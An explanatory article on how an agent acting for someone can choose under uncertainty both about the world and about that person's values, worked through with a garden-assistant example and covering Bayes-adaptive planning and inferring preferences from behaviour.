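# Choosing actions when both the world and human values are uncertain

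## The decision problem: an agent unsure of the world and of what people want

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choice will lead to. Under the standard rule, the agent considers how likely each possible result is and how good it would be, then takes the action that does best on average. The likelihoods may be rough guesses, but economists and philosophers tend to assume that the agent knows what it wants, and so knows how good each result would be.

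That assumption easily fails when one party acts for another. A doctor who recommends a test has to judge how much this patient would mind each thing that could go wrong, and a program that tends a garden has to judge what the garden's owner would mind. Such an agent is uncertain about what its actions will cause (world uncertainty) and about how much people value the possible results (value uncertainty). Researchers have studied world uncertainty far more than value uncertainty. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, still call value uncertainty underexplored.

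### What goes into a decision

An action is something the agent can do. An outcome is a result of an action, and its description must include whatever the people affected care about. It is easy to describe outcomes too coarsely. London and Mohseni give the example of an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange and both claim it. As long as they see only two outcomes, sharing the orange and fighting over it, neither prefers one to the other. Then they notice that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. The choice becomes easy because "sharing" now splits into a division that suits both and one that suits neither.

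A world model is a hypothesis that gives the probability of each outcome for each action. A utility function is a hypothesis that gives each outcome a number for how good it is for the person or people the agent serves.

The size of these numbers is meaningful, as well as their order. The usual way to measure it is the standard gamble, which Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) describe in its medical form in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*. An interviewer asks a patient to imagine having a health condition that limits their activities, and being offered a pill that cures it with some probability and otherwise causes a painless death. The interviewer varies the probability until the patient changes their answer about whether they would take the pill. A patient who would take it when the chance of cure is above 95% and refuse it when the chance is below 95% has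 given life with the condition a utility of 0.95, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1.

With one world model and one utility function in hand, the agent can compute the expected utility of an action, the average of the utilities of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities. In symbols close to those of Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, with *a* for an action, *s* for an outcome and *u* for the utility function:

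EU(*a*, *u*) = Σ Pr(*s* | *a*) × *u*(*s*), summed over all outcomes *s*.

To maximize expected utility is to work out this sum for every available action and take the action with the largest total.

The best-known defence of maximizing average utility is a family of theorems that began with John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. If an agent's preferences meet a few consistency conditions (it never prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, for instance), then its choices maximize the average of some utility function. London and Mohseni point out that the strongest arguments of this kind assume the agent starts with a stable set of values, which actual people, machines and institutions often lack. The theorems are therefore good support for acting on a utility function that an agent already has, but little help to an agent that is still trying to find out which one to use.

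A prior is the probability an agent gives a hypothesis before taking some evidence into account, and a posterior is the probability it gives afterwards. The agent uses Bayes' rule to calculate the posteriors, multiplying each hypothesis's prior by the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis were true, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one. The rule works the same way whether the hypothesis is a world model or a utility function.

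### The garden example

Suppose a garden assistant's job is to weed a flower bed beside a pond where frogs live. It can spray weedkiller, weed by hand or do nothing. Spray leaves the bed clean, but with probability 0.2 it drifts into the pond and kills the frogs. Weeding by hand is certain to leave the bed half clean, and doing nothing is certain to leave it overgrown. The assistant is unsure how much its owner cares about frogs. It assigns probability 0.3 to the owner caring a lot and 0.7 to the owner caring little.

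| Outcome | Probability if it sprays | Probability if it weeds by hand | Probability if it does nothing | Utility if the owner cares little (0.7) | Utility if the owner cares a lot (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean bed, frogs alive | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Clean bed, frogs dead | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 8 | −30 |
| Half-clean bed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Overgrown bed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two utility functions agree on three of the four outcomes and differ only on the second row, a clean bed with dead frogs. One owner considers this slightly worse than a clean bed with live frogs, and the other considers it a disaster. A standard gamble measures how bad it is for the second owner. This owner would choose a gamble between a clean bed with live frogs and a clean bed with dead ones over a certain half-clean bed only if the chance of dead frogs were below 0.1. At 0.1, the gamble's expected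 utility is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6, the same as that of the half-clean bed.

(The example also assumes that the two utility columns share a scale, so that a point for one owner counts as much as a point for the other. Nothing in either owner's own preferences guarantees this.)

The 0.2 has two possible readings. The assistant may have a single world model in which gusts are unpredictable and one spraying in five reaches the pond. Or it may have two world models, one in which today's wind is sure to carry the spray to the pond (probability 0.2) and one in which it is sure not to (probability 0.8). Both readings count as world uncertainty and lead to the same averages, but they differ when the assistant can investigate. Checking the weathervane could show which of two models is right, whereas no observation can remove chance that is built into a model.

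The 0.3 represents uncertainty about the owner's values, and evidence can change it too. Suppose the assistant finds a hand-painted sign asking visitors not to disturb the frogs, and an owner who cares a lot is three times as likely to put up such a sign as one who cares little. The prior odds of 3 to 7 then become posterior odds of 9 to 7, a probability of about 0.56. The example has no such sign, so the probability stays at 0.3.

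### Taking away one piece of knowledge at a time

An assistant that knows everything it needs can choose by comparing three numbers, without any averaging. If the air is still and the spray will stay on the bed, spraying is worth 10 to either owner and weeding is worth 6, so the assistant should spray. If the spray is sure to drift and the owner cares little, spraying is still better, by 8 to 6. If it is sure to drift and the owner cares a lot, the assistant should weed by hand, because weeding is worth 6 and spraying is worth −30.

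An assistant that knows the owner but not the wind faces the textbook problem of choice under uncertainty. For an owner who cares little, spraying has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 9.6, so the assistant should spray. Better information about the wind would not change that, because even the worse result of spraying is worth 8. For an owner who cares a lot, the expected utility of spraying is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30) = 2, so the assistant should weed. But if the forecast chance of drift fell below 0.1, spraying would be the better choice for this owner too.

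If the assistant knows the wind but not what its owner wants, its ignorance is harmless in still air, because the possible owners differ only over dead frogs and no frogs will die. Boutilier points out that, in general, the utilities of outcomes that cannot happen don't affect a decision, so an agent can often choose well while knowing little about what its user wants.

If the spray is sure to drift, however, not knowing the owner matters a lot. The assistant can predict exactly what spraying will do, but not whether the result is worth 8 or −30. The average is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × (−30) = −3.4, so it should weed. Its owner would probably have preferred the spray. It weeds anyway because weeding loses only 2 points if the owner cares little, while spraying loses 36 if the owner cares a lot.

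The assistant could harm things its owner cares about if it simplified the problem by settling on one utility function. If it adopted the likelier one, it would ignore a 30% chance that its owner would be horrified. It could instead take its instructions literally, but Van Roy (2025), in the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, uses the story of King Midas to show where that can lead. The king wishes that everything he touches would turn to gold, the genie grants exactly this, and the king loses his food, his water and his daughter. An owner who says "get rid of the weeds" has similarly left out the frogs. If the assistant assigned a utility of 10 to every clean bed because that was the literal request, it would spray in any wind.

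Finally, the assistant may know neither the wind nor what the owner wants. Spraying could then be worth 10, 8 or −30, so the assistant has a distribution of possible values for the action instead of one number. To describe its beliefs, it needs a joint distribution, which gives a probability to each pair of a world model and a utility function. It can then use these probabilities to compute a single average value for each action.

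### Where the idea came from

An earlier response to value uncertainty did not put probabilities on utility functions. London and Mohseni describe a procedure that the philosopher Isaac Levi set out in 1990 for people who cannot reconcile their own values. Such a person considers every possible weighting of the competing values and keeps each act that comes out best under at least one weighting. Applied to the two utility columns in the garden example, this eliminates doing nothing and keeps both spraying and weeding. That result is sensible, but it doesn't tell the assistant which of the two to choose. Assigning probabilities to the utility functions would settle the choice, but someone would have to justify those probabilities.

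Levi's reasons for caution were that people who could reconcile their values sometimes lack the time to do so before a decision, and that two values sometimes have no correct rate of exchange. The 0.3 in the garden example fits neither case, because it assumes that the owner has settled feelings about frogs and the assistant has yet to learn them. If the owner is undecided, it is less clear what the 0.3 is a probability of.

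The probabilistic approach developed in medical decision aids. In *Utilities as Random Variables*, Chajewska and Koller (2000) criticize traditional decision theory for ignoring uncertainty about a user's utilities, which forces an adviser to elicit the entire utility function from each new person. Their test case was prenatal diagnosis, where two tests can detect Down's syndrome early in a pregnancy but both raise the risk of miscarriage. Combining the type of test, the status of the fetus, the possible loss of the pregnancy, what the parents knew and the prospects of a later pregnancy gave 108 distinct outcomes, or 66 without the very unlikely ones. Interviewers in this field covered about ten outcomes an hour, so an interview covering all 66 would take more than six hours. Practitioners also told Chajewska and Koller that inconsistent answers became much more common after the first few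 questions.

Clinicians often made do with one "universal" utility function, which had led to a recommendation that all women over 35 have a test. Chajewska and colleagues found that in their model the best choice depended heavily on the patient, above all on her attitudes to miscarriage and to having a child with Down's syndrome, so a single recommendation for all was hard to defend.

They proposed treating the utility of each outcome as a random variable, a quantity with a probability distribution over its possible values. Medical centres already held databases of earlier patients' utilities, which can be used to estimate a prior for the next patient. This prior can account for the possibility that the population falls into clusters with quite different values. The program updates the distribution after each answer the patient gives. It picks the questions whose answers should most improve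 the decision, and stops asking once the expected loss from stopping is small enough.

Two years later, Boutilier generalized this idea by using a probability density over all possible utility functions for a given set of outcomes. Boutilier assumes that the system already knows the probability of each outcome under each choice, so it only has to learn the user's utility function. This is a reasonable simplification for a clinic with good statistics on miscarriage, but not for an agent in an unfamiliar environment, which also has to learn what its actions will do.

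Daniel Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, opened up both halves, for quite different reasons. Dewey was worried about machines far more intelligent than people, and about reinforcement learning, the method of training an agent to maximize a reward signal. An agent of that kind has the goal of getting reward. People have other goals, and Dewey expected a powerful reward-maximizer to work at cross-purposes to them. The alternative was an agent that Dewey called a value learner. Its designers give it a pool of possible utility functions and a way to assign each one a probability in the light of the interaction history, the record of everything the agent has done and observed. If *h* is such a history, its value to the agent is

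Σ P(*U* | *h*) × *U*(*h*), summed over all utility functions *U* in the pool.

The utility functions here assign values to whole histories rather than single outcomes, but the averaging is the same as in the garden example. The LessWrong wiki entry *Value Learning* likens the design to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which has unlimited computing power and weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment. Dewey's agent also has to predict which histories its actions will lead to, so it is uncertain about both the world and values.

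According to Dewey, a value learner can learn any utility function, provided that its designers tell it what counts as evidence about that function. This is not a major obstacle in the clinic, where the patient's answers to questions provide noisy evidence. A garden assistant has much less evidence. For example, its owner may have watched last year's spraying without comment. Before the assistant could learn anything from that silence, its designers would have to specify in P(*U* | *h*) whether it is evidence that the owner doesn't care about frogs or only that the owner hadn't noticed them.

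## Combining the two uncertainties for a single action

Given a joint distribution, the assistant can calculate an action's value by evaluating it under each pair of world model and utility function and averaging the results, weighted by the probability of each pair.

Let *w* stand for a world model and P(*w*, *u*) for the probability of a pair. The probability that action *a* turns out to be worth exactly *v* is

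P(*v* | *a*) = Σ P(*w*, *u*) × Pr(*s* | *a*, *w*), summed over every *w*, *u* and *s* for which *u*(*s*) = *v*.

The mean of this distribution is the expected value of the action:

EV(*a*) = Σ P(*w*, *u*) × Pr(*s* | *a*, *w*) × *u*(*s*), summed over every *w*, *u* and *s*.

One version of the garden example has two world models, one in which the spray stays on the bed and one in which it drifts into the pond. If the wind is independent of how the owner feels about frogs, the probability of each pair of world model and value hypothesis is the product of their separate probabilities.

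| Spray | Owner | Probability of the pair | Utility of spraying | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays on the bed | Cares little | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 10 | 5.60 |
| Stays on the bed | Cares a lot | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | 10 | 2.40 |
| Drifts | Cares little | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | 8 | 1.12 |
| Drifts | Cares a lot | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | −30 | −1.80 |

Spraying is therefore worth 10 with probability 0.80, 8 with probability 0.14 and −30 with probability 0.06, so its mean value is 7.32. Weeding by hand is worth 6 regardless of the wind or the owner. An assistant that maximizes the mean will therefore spray, accepting a 6% chance of horrifying its owner to get a cleaner bed the rest of the time.

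The order of averaging makes no difference. Averaging over the wind first gives 9.6 for an owner who cares little and 2 for one who cares a lot, and averaging over the owners then gives 0.7 × 9.6 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.32. In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, the version of decision theory that London and Mohseni use, this holds for any way of dividing up the possibilities. The mean does depend on the units of each utility function. Boutilier calls this mean "expected expected utility" and warns that decisions based on it are sensitive to the choice of units.

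The table gives the distribution of what spraying will turn out to be worth, which can differ from the distribution of its expected utility. Sundgren observes in *Expected Utility from Multinomial Second-order Probability Distributions* that expected utility is itself a random quantity when the probabilities and utilities that go into it are uncertain. With two world models the two distributions are the same, because each model makes the result certain. But if the assistant has a single world model in which one spraying in five drifts by chance, the expected utility of spraying can only be 9.6 or 2, depending on the owner. The mean is still 7.32, but −30 is no longer a possible value. To find out how badly things could go, the assistant needs the distribution over results.

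### Estimating the distribution by sampling

The garden has four pairs, but a realistic problem may have millions, or a continuous range of them. The assistant can then estimate the distribution by simulation:

1. Draw a world model and a utility function together from the joint distribution.
2. Simulate the action in that world model to get an outcome.
3. Score the outcome with that utility function.
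4. Record the score and start again with a new draw.

The recorded scores approximate the distribution, and their average approximates the mean. The agent doesn't have to list all its hypotheses. Armstrong (2015) notes in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* that the agent doesn't need to store the utility functions or the possible worlds explicitly, as long as it can calculate or estimate the weighted sum.

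Rare disasters make the estimate unreliable when there are few draws. In twenty draws for the garden, the −30 has a 29% chance of never coming up, and the assistant would then think spraying almost risk-free. With a hundred draws, the average score for spraying still falls below 6 about 8% of the time, and the assistant weeds when it should have sprayed. With a thousand draws, this almost never happens.

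### Where the spread comes from

The variance of an action's value is the average squared distance from its mean. For spraying, the variance is 89.4, so the standard deviation is about 9.5 points. We can ask how much of this variance comes from uncertainty about the wind and how much from uncertainty about the owner's values.

Averaging over the wind isolates value uncertainty. Spraying is then worth 9.6 with probability 0.7 or 2 with probability 0.3, depending on the owner's values, and the variance is 12.1. Averaging over the owner's possible values isolates world uncertainty. Spraying is then worth 10 if the spray stays on the bed and −3.4 if it drifts, and the variance is 28.7. The two variances sum to 40.9, less than half the total variance. The remaining 48.5 comes from the interaction between the two uncertainties.

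The interaction arises because drift matters far more to one owner than to the other. Drift lowers the value of the outcome by 2 points (from 10 to 8) for an owner who cares little about the frogs and by 40 points (from 10 to −30) for one who cares a lot, a difference of 38. The interaction is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 38² = 48.5. If drift lowered the value equally for both owners, the interaction would be zero and the two separate parts would account for the whole variance. The −30 outcome requires both drift and an owner who cares a lot, so neither the wind alone nor the owner alone can explain most of the variance.

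The share of the variance due to values therefore depends on whether the assistant already knows the wind. If it learns only its owner's values, the variance falls by 12.1 on average. If it already knows the wind, learning the values lowers the variance by 60.6 on average, because this also removes the interaction. Likewise, learning the wind lowers the variance by 28.7 on average if the assistant doesn't know its owner's values, and by 77.2 if it does. A particular discovery can have a different effect from these averages. The variance falls to zero if the assistant discovers that the air is still, but rises to 303, more than three times its initial value, if it discovers that the spray is sure to drift.

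(The parts add up this neatly only when the two unknowns are independent. When they are correlated, part of the spread belongs to both in a way that the calculation cannot divide.)

### When averages are enough

An assistant that only wants the mean can often skip the pairs. Suppose that the two unknowns are independent, so that P(*w*, *u*) = P(*w*) × P(*u*), and that the assistant makes a single decision. For a fixed outcome *s*, the factor Pr(*s* | *a*, *w*) does not involve the utility function and the factor *u*(*s*) does not involve the world model. The sum over pairs therefore splits into a product of two sums:

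EV(*a*) = Σ [Σ P(*w*) × Pr(*s* | *a*, *w*)] × [Σ P(*u*) × *u*(*s*)],

where the outer sum runs over outcomes, the left bracket over world models and the right bracket over utility functions. The left bracket is the averaged probability of the outcome and the right bracket is its average utility. Nothing else about the assistant's beliefs affects the mean.

In the garden example, the average utility of a clean bed with dead frogs is −3.4. Both owners agree on the utilities of the other three outcomes, so averaging doesn't change them. Spraying is then worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−3.4) = 7.32, as before.

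Boutilier proved this result for an agent that knows the effects of its choices. Expected utility is linear in the utility function, so an agent with a probability density over utility functions can replace the density with its mean. The result also holds for an agent that is unsure of the world, if its uncertainty about the world is independent of its uncertainty about utilities. With 50 world models and 40 utility functions, for example, the agent averages 90 hypotheses instead of 2,000 pairs.

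A rule that gives extra weight to bad results can't use these averages, because the average of −3.4 hides the −30 that went into it. The averages must also be for complete outcomes, since averages for parts of an outcome can mislead. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a service recommends two films out of four and wants the user to enjoy at least one. The user is equally likely to be either of two types. Film 1 is almost sure to please the first type and disappoint the second, and film 2 does the opposite. Films 3 and 4 each have a 73% chance of pleasing one type and a 50% chance of pleasing the other. Averaged over the two types, films 3 and 4 each have a 62% chance of pleasing the user and films 1 and 2 each have 50%, yet recommending films 1 and 2 together is almost sure to succeed.

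A service that ranks the films one by one will recommend films 3 and 4, which leaves a 0.27 × 0.5, or 13.5%, chance that the user enjoys neither. The user will almost certainly like film 1 or film 2. Boutilier's result still holds, but the outcome to be scored is a pair of films, and knowing the average appeal of single films isn't enough to calculate the average utility of a pair.

### When the two unknowns go together

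Independence is a convenient and common assumption. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) describes it as usual practice for agents that learn by trial and error, because it lets them keep a separate belief about each unknown probability and each unknown reward. But it can easily be false. Owners who like frogs might leave gaps in the hedge for them to come and go, and those gaps also let the wind through. An assistant that has not seen the hedge should then think drift more likely if its owner likes frogs. Evidence can also link two unknowns that began as independent, because what people do depends on both what they want and what they expect to happen.

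For any two uncertain quantities, the average of their product is the product of their averages plus their covariance, which measures how far they rise and fall together. Applied to each outcome, this gives a formula for the mean that needs no assumption of independence:

EV(*a*) = Σ [averaged probability of *s* × average utility of *s* + Cov(Pr(*s* | *a*, *w*), *u*(*s*))], summed over all outcomes.

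Suppose that the probability of drift is still 0.2 and the probability of a frog-loving owner is still 0.3, but the probability of both together is 0.15 instead of 0.06. Then drift coincides with an indifferent owner with probability 0.05, and the frogs are safe with probability 0.8. The mean for spraying becomes

0.8 × 10 + 0.05 × 8 + 0.15 × (−30) = 3.90.

Weeding is still worth 6, so the assistant should now weed. The whole fall from 7.32 to 3.90 comes from one covariance term, the one for a clean bed with dead frogs. The average product of that outcome's probability and its utility is 0.05 × 8 + 0.15 × (−30) = −4.1, while the product of their averages is 0.2 × (−3.4) = −0.68. The covariance is the difference, −3.42.

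A much weaker dependence can also change the decision. If *q* is the probability that drift and a frog-loving owner coincide, spraying is worth 9.6 − 38*q*, which drops below 6 once *q* passes about 0.095. If the probability of drift is 0.2 and that of a frog-loving owner is 0.3, *q* could be anything from 0 to 0.2, so spraying could be worth anything from 9.6 down to 2. An assistant that knows only the two separate probabilities does not have enough information to choose.

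Armstrong's formula for an agent that learns values builds the dependence in. In symbols close to Armstrong's own, with *e* for the evidence so far, the agent takes the action with the largest

Σ P(*w* | *e*, *a*) × [Σ P(*u* is correct | *w*) × *u*(*w*)],

where the outer sum runs over worlds and the inner one over utility functions. A "world" here is a complete course of events, including anything that people tell the agent along the way. The probability that a utility function is correct can therefore differ from world to world. It need not reach 0 or 1 in any of them, so the agent can remain unsure of the right values even after collecting all the relevant information.

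Armstrong shows what goes wrong without the dependence with a deliberately absurd agent that is 50–50 on whether it ought to bake cakes or kill people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. Each cake is worth 1 if cakes are what matters, and each death is worth 1 if deaths are. The agent can also ask first, and will accept the answer completely. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, because that has an expected value of 1.5, compared with 0.5 for baking a cake. If it asks, it will either hear "cake" and bake one cake, worth 1, or hear "death" and cause three deaths, worth 3. That averages 2, so it should ask.

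If we replace the probability that *u* is correct in a given world with the probability that it is correct given the evidence and the action, the agent gives each utility function a probability of 0.5 even in the worlds where it has been told the answer. The cake it would bake after hearing "cake" scores 0.5, and the three deaths it would cause after hearing "death" score 1.5. Asking averages 1, less than the 1.5 from not asking, so the agent prefers not to ask. Armstrong thinks this mistake is easy to make without noticing, and finds the two versions of the formula mixed together in Dewey's 2011 paper on value learners.

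### Why world models cannot be averaged over several steps

Averaging the world models did no harm in the garden example with only one decision. Now suppose the assistant has bought a guard meant to keep spray out of the pond, but has not tried it. The guard either always works or never works, which the assistant considers equally likely. The assistant plans to spray twice.

The guard will work both times with probability 0.5, because a guard that works once will work again. But if the assistant first averages its two world models, the resulting model treats the guard as working half the time, independently on each use, so the probability of two successes is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The averaged model also gives probability 0.5 to one success and one failure, which is impossible under either original model.

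*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) compares a fair coin with one that lands either always heads or always tails. A forecast of a single toss, called a marginal prediction, is the same for both coins. A joint prediction, which covers several tosses together, differs between them from two tosses onward, and the gap widens with more tosses. Wen and colleagues compare a coin that lands tails a third of the time with one that has a one-in-three chance of always landing tails. The probability of ten tails in a row is 1 in 59,049 for the first coin and 1 in 3 for the second.

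Averaging the utility functions causes a similar problem once the assistant can learn between decisions. The average utility of dead frogs is −3.4, but the owner's actual utility is either 8 or −30, and a remark over the fence might reveal which. An assistant that kept only the average could not use the remark.

Machine-learning systems are prone to this mistake because researchers mostly judge them on marginal predictions. Osband and colleagues generated random classification problems and compared seven carefully tuned methods, including an ordinary neural network with no special treatment of uncertainty. On single predictions, the methods' errors, measured as distance from the correct probabilities, ranged only from 0.122 to 0.130. On ten predictions at once, the ordinary network's error was 1.37 and the best method's was 0.95. Three of the most popular ways of representing uncertainty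 in neural networks did no better than the ordinary network on this joint test. The best method needed orders of magnitude more computation than the others.

In a task that required repeated choices between options with unknown payoffs, a method's performance was closely related to the quality of its joint predictions but not significantly related to the quality of its marginal ones. This fits a guarantee that Wen and colleagues prove for rewards between 0 and 1. If *d* is the error in the joint prediction of everything the reward depends on, acting on that prediction lowers expected reward by at most √(2*d*). There is no such guarantee for an agent whose predictions are accurate only individually.

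### Carrying beliefs in the state

The usual model of acting step by step is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. To plan in such a process, an agent has to know the probabilities. Michael Duff's 2002 Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, which has roots in 1960s control theory, removes that requirement by adding the agent's beliefs about the probabilities to the state.

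Ghavamzadeh and colleagues call the combination of a physical state *s* and a belief *b* a hyper-state. When the agent acts, it arrives in a new physical state *s′* and uses Bayes' rule to turn *b* into a new belief *b′*. There is no chance in the belief update once *s′* is fixed. So although the agent doesn't know how the world works, it does know how its hyper-states behave, and it can plan over them as in any other decision process. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the value of a hyper-state as

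V(*s*, *b*) = max over *a* of [R(*s*, *a*) + γ × Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *b*, *a*) × V(*s′*, *b′*)], where the sum is over next states *s′*.

The probability P(*s′* | *s*, *b*, *a*) is an average over world models. Averaging is safe here because it covers only one step, and the next step uses the updated belief. With the new guard, the agent predicts a first success with probability 0.5. If the guard succeeds, the agent's belief that it works rises to 1, and the agent predicts a second success with certainty. The agent therefore correctly assigns two successes a probability of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

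The assistant now also has an old guard, which works at random half the time, and it scores 1 point for each spraying that stays out of the pond (with γ = 1). If it starts with the old guard, it can expect 0.5 now and 0.5 next time, a total of 1. If it starts with the new guard, half the time it succeeds and can count on succeeding again, for a total of 2. The other half of the time it fails and switches to the old guard, for an expected total of 0.5. The average is 1.25, so it should try the new guard first. An agent that had merged its models would treat the two guards as identical.

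The assistant tries the new guard without being told to experiment, because the equation includes how useful the information will be later. A policy that maximizes the value in this equation is called Bayes-optimal. It does worse than the policy of an agent that knew the truth from the start, which would average 1.5 in this example, because the assistant gives up some value while learning which guard to use. Some approximate methods add a further incentive to explore. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes an intrinsic reward that depends on the agent's beliefs and not on the physical state. This is slightly awkward for an agent that acts on someone's behalf, because the reward for learning isn't part of what that person values.

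The main drawback is the amount of computation. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues count |*S*|<sup>*t*</sup> reachable hyper-states after *t* steps for a process with |*S*| physical states. Five physical states and ten steps already give almost ten million hyper-states, so only tiny problems can be solved exactly.

*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) describes a planner that avoids much of the computation by using a version of the sampling procedure above. The planner draws one world model from its current beliefs, keeps it for an entire simulated future, and then draws another for the next simulation. Drawing a new model from the same beliefs at every step would repeat the 0.25 mistake, and updating the beliefs before each draw would take a lot of computation. Keeping one model fixed throughout a simulation gives the right probabilities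 without any updating. Guez and colleagues prove that the planner approaches the Bayes-optimal policy as the number of simulations grows. On a standard maze problem it earned an average of 965 points, against 818 for the best other method they tested. On an easier problem the scores were almost equal, at 387.6 and 386.

Keeping a whole belief is most useful when an agent has to go out of its way to learn something. In *Bayesian Policy Optimization for Model Uncertainty*, Lee, Hou and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network that takes both the physical state and the belief as inputs, and compared it with one that received only the most likely model. The network given the belief did clearly better on two tasks that reward deliberate information-gathering. The two did about equally well on tasks where an agent learns what it needs in the normal course of acting.

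In principle, all of this can apply to values too. But Guez and colleagues assume that the agent knows the reward for each state and action, and Ghavamzadeh and colleagues report that most work does the same, on the grounds that designers choose the reward while the world has to be discovered. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) still defines the Bayes-adaptive process with a belief over how the world changes but none over rewards.

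To drop the assumption, a designer adds the unknown features of the reward function to the belief. The reward in the equation for V(*s*, *b*) then becomes an average over the reward functions that the agent thinks possible, as in Lee and colleagues' version. *VariBAD* (2019) keeps one joint belief over reward functions and transition functions, so it can represent the kind of dependence that made the assistant put down the sprayer. In *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the update for such a belief is

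*b′*(θ) ∝ *b*(θ) × P(*s′* | *s*, *a*, θ) × P(*r* | *s*, *a*, θ),

where θ specifies both a world model and a reward function, *r* is the reward received, and the symbol ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to one. A hypothesis gains probability if it predicted the new state well and also if it predicted the reward well.

The last factor assumes that the agent sees its reward after every step. This is true of a program that plays a game with a displayed score, but not of a garden assistant. The assistant needs to replace that factor with the probability that an owner with given values would say or do what this owner has just said or done.

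## Learning the weights from what people do

Suppose the garden assistant learns that its owner sprayed the same bed herself last year. Someone who loves frogs has a reason not to spray, so this is some evidence that she cares little about them. The strength of this evidence depends on what she believed the spray would do and on how reliably she acts on her own preferences.

The usual model has a place for each of these. Let *u* be the owner's utility function, *m* the world model in her own head (which may differ from every world model the assistant considers), and β a number, zero or more, for how reliably she picks better options over worse ones. The probability that she takes action *a* is

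P(*a* | *u*, *m*, β) = exp(β × EU(*a*, *u*, *m*)) / Σ exp(β × EU(*a′*, *u*, *m*)), summed over every action *a′* open to her,

where EU(*a*, *u*, *m*) is the expected utility of the action calculated with her beliefs and not the assistant's. Bayes' rule turns this around:

P(*u*, *m* | *a*) ∝ P(*u*, *m*) × P(*a* | *u*, *m*, β).

The utility function ranks outcomes, and her beliefs convert that into a ranking of actions. β determines how much evidence a single choice provides. At β = 0 she acts at random and the assistant learns nothing, and as β grows she almost always takes the action she ranks highest. The sum in the formula also assumes that the assistant knows what her other options were. If the shed was locked and the sprayer was all she had, her spraying isn't evidence of how much she cares about frogs.

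Economists and computer scientists arrived separately at this formula, known as softmax or Boltzmann rationality. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces and compares how they did so. Economists use the formula to estimate what consumers want, and computer scientists use it in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function (a utility function that scores each step) from someone's behaviour. The largest application that Rawat and Rust know of fitted a preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

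The two fields explain the randomness differently. In the economists' version, people always take their best option, but partly for reasons an observer can't see. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which dates from 2007, treats the same deviations as mistakes. Both give the same formula for a single choice, but an assistant that will act for the owner needs to know which explanation is right. If she sprayed because her back hurt, the assistant should take her back into account this year, but if she sprayed by mistake, it shouldn't repeat the mistake.

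The formula also applies to answers to questions. When someone compares two options, it becomes the Bradley–Terry model, which Zhou and Biyik (2026) use in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* to learn a reward function from comparisons between pairs of behaviours. Each comparison gives at most one bit of information, so learning a complicated reward function this way can take thousands of comparisons.

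### What last year's spraying is evidence of

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the owner chose between spraying and hand-weeding, and that people choose the option that best fits their own values 90% of the time, however much is at stake. The assistant starts with a probability of 0.30 that she cares a lot about frogs.

If she knew of the 20% risk of drift, spraying was worth 9.6 to her if she cares little and 2 if she cares a lot, against 6 for weeding. She would then have sprayed with probability 0.9 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. The probability that she cares a lot falls to

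(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.045.

If she thought the spray never drifts, spraying was worth 10 to her however she feels about frogs. Either kind of owner would have sprayed with probability 0.9, so the probability stays at 0.30.

She may also have known whether the spray reaches the pond, which the assistant doesn't know. If she did, and if the drift depends on something lasting, such as how air moves between the bed and the water, then her choice last year is evidence about the drift now as well as about her values.

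| Spray | Owner | Prior | Probability that she sprays | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays on the bed | Cares little | 0.56 | 0.9 | 0.592 |
| Stays on the bed | Cares a lot | 0.24 | 0.9 | 0.254 |
| Drifts | Cares little | 0.14 | 0.9 | 0.148 |
| Drifts | Cares a lot | 0.06 | 0.1 | 0.007 |

The probability of drift has fallen from 0.20 to 0.155, and the probability that she cares a lot from 0.30 to 0.261. Multiplying the two new probabilities gives 0.040 for the dangerous combination, nearly six times the correct 0.007. Spraying has an expected value of 9.42 under the correct posterior, but an assistant that kept only the two separate probabilities would calculate 8.16. The difference is again the covariance term, which this time raises the value of spraying because her choice last year almost rules out the one combination in which spraying is a disaster. Both values exceed the 6 for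 weeding, so the mistake doesn't change the assistant's choice here.

The flat 90% assumes that people make large mistakes as often as small ones, whereas the softmax formula makes larger mistakes rarer. Setting β to about 0.61 keeps the 90% for an owner who cares little about frogs and knows of the 20% risk, and the first answer barely changes, from 0.045 to 0.037. But an owner who loves frogs and knows that the spray will drift is choosing between options worth 6 and −30, and the softmax formula puts her chance of spraying below one in three billion, compared with one in ten under the flat rule. Neither number is very believable, because she might simply have picked up the wrong bottle.

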